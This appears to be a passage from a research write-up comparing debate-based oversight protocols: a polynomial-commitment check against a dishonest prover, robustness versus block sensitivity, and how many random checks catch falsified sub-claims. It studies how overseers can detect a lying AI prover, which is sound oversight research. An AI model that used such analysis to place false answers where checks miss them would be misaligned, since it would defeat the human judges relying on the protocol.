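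If the prover wants the second answer to be 26, it must commit to a different polynomial, such as $F(t)+t-1$. The judge picks a random $t$, say 7, and asks the prover for the values of $G$ and the committed polynomial there. These are 15 and 29, but the oracle returns $15^2 = 225$, which is 23 modulo 101. The false polynomial agrees with $F$ only at $t=1$, so the judge had a $\frac{1}{101}$ chance of missing the lie. The actual protocol uses a much larger set of numbers. Its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length, and it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

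The judge's one query was about 15, which the computation never queried. A human judge usually cannot answer such a query. One can convert any table of stored answers into a low-degree polynomial, and Chen and colleagues suggest doing this with a database such as the web. But the polynomial's value at a random point is a weighted sum of nearly all the entries. A trusted party who holds the whole table can calculate that sum, but a judge who has to collect the entries from lawyers would need nearly all of them to answer one query.

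The theorem requires the polynomial to match the oracle exactly, with no exceptions for a dishonest prover to exploit. Human judgement may well have simpler structure than an arbitrary table. A lawyer's view of a contract's risk might be close to a weighted sum of a few features, for instance, but a close match is not enough. So the result is useful for trusted databases, but gives little reason to expect one-query checks of human opinion.

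### How robustness compares with block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$, measures how easily false sub-claims could overturn a conclusion. Li and colleagues show that if a computation is ε-robust, its $\rho$ is at most about $1/\varepsilon$. The proof gives each of the $\ell$ answers a weight of $1/(\varepsilon\ell)$, so all the weights add up to $1/\varepsilon$. Reversing the output requires changing more than $\varepsilon\ell$ answers, so the weights of any set of answers that can reverse it add up to more than 1. For ε = 1 per cent, $\rho$ is at most 100.

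The reverse doesn't hold, because robustness gives every answer equal weight. Suppose a computation involves 10,000 questions, but its output is the majority vote of only three, all answered yes. Changing two of those answers reverses the output, so ε must be below 0.02 per cent, yet $\rho$ is only 1.5. An opponent who checks one of the three at random finds a falsified answer at least two times out of three, whereas 300 checks chosen uniformly from all 10,000 questions would usually miss all three.

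The instructions can partly correct for this by repeating important questions. If the computation asks each of the three questions 5,001 times and follows the majority answer to each, it asks 25,000 questions. Reversing the output now takes 5,002 changed answers, or about 20 per cent of them. This assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Repetition doesn't help with the contract review, because all 2,000 clauses are equally important.

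The two approaches also differ in how much the prover must write. Li and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' protocols need an explicit circuit fixed at the start, whereas their own debater can invent sub-claims as the debate proceeds. In the three-level tree, each claim has 99 sub-claims, and the debater says at every level that 66 of the 99 are true. A false conclusion then requires at least 17 false answers at each level, so at least $17^3 = 4{,}913$ among the 970,299 claims at the bottom. Finding one of these false answers with 99 per cent probability takes about 910 uniformly random checks, compared with 293 human judgements in the debate. The single prover must also answer all 970,299 claims, while the debater states about 87,000 answers over the 293 debates.

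Doubly-efficient debate needs far fewer human judgements than either, but its judge depends on an opponent who can find the false answer. When a conclusion rests on thousands of roughly equal pieces of evidence, a few hundred random checks can replace that opponent.

A fixed circuit also requires somebody who can write the instructions. In Chen and colleagues' model, the judge knows exactly which computation the prover should carry out and lacks only the time to do it. They list the case where people cannot describe how to do the task as an open problem.
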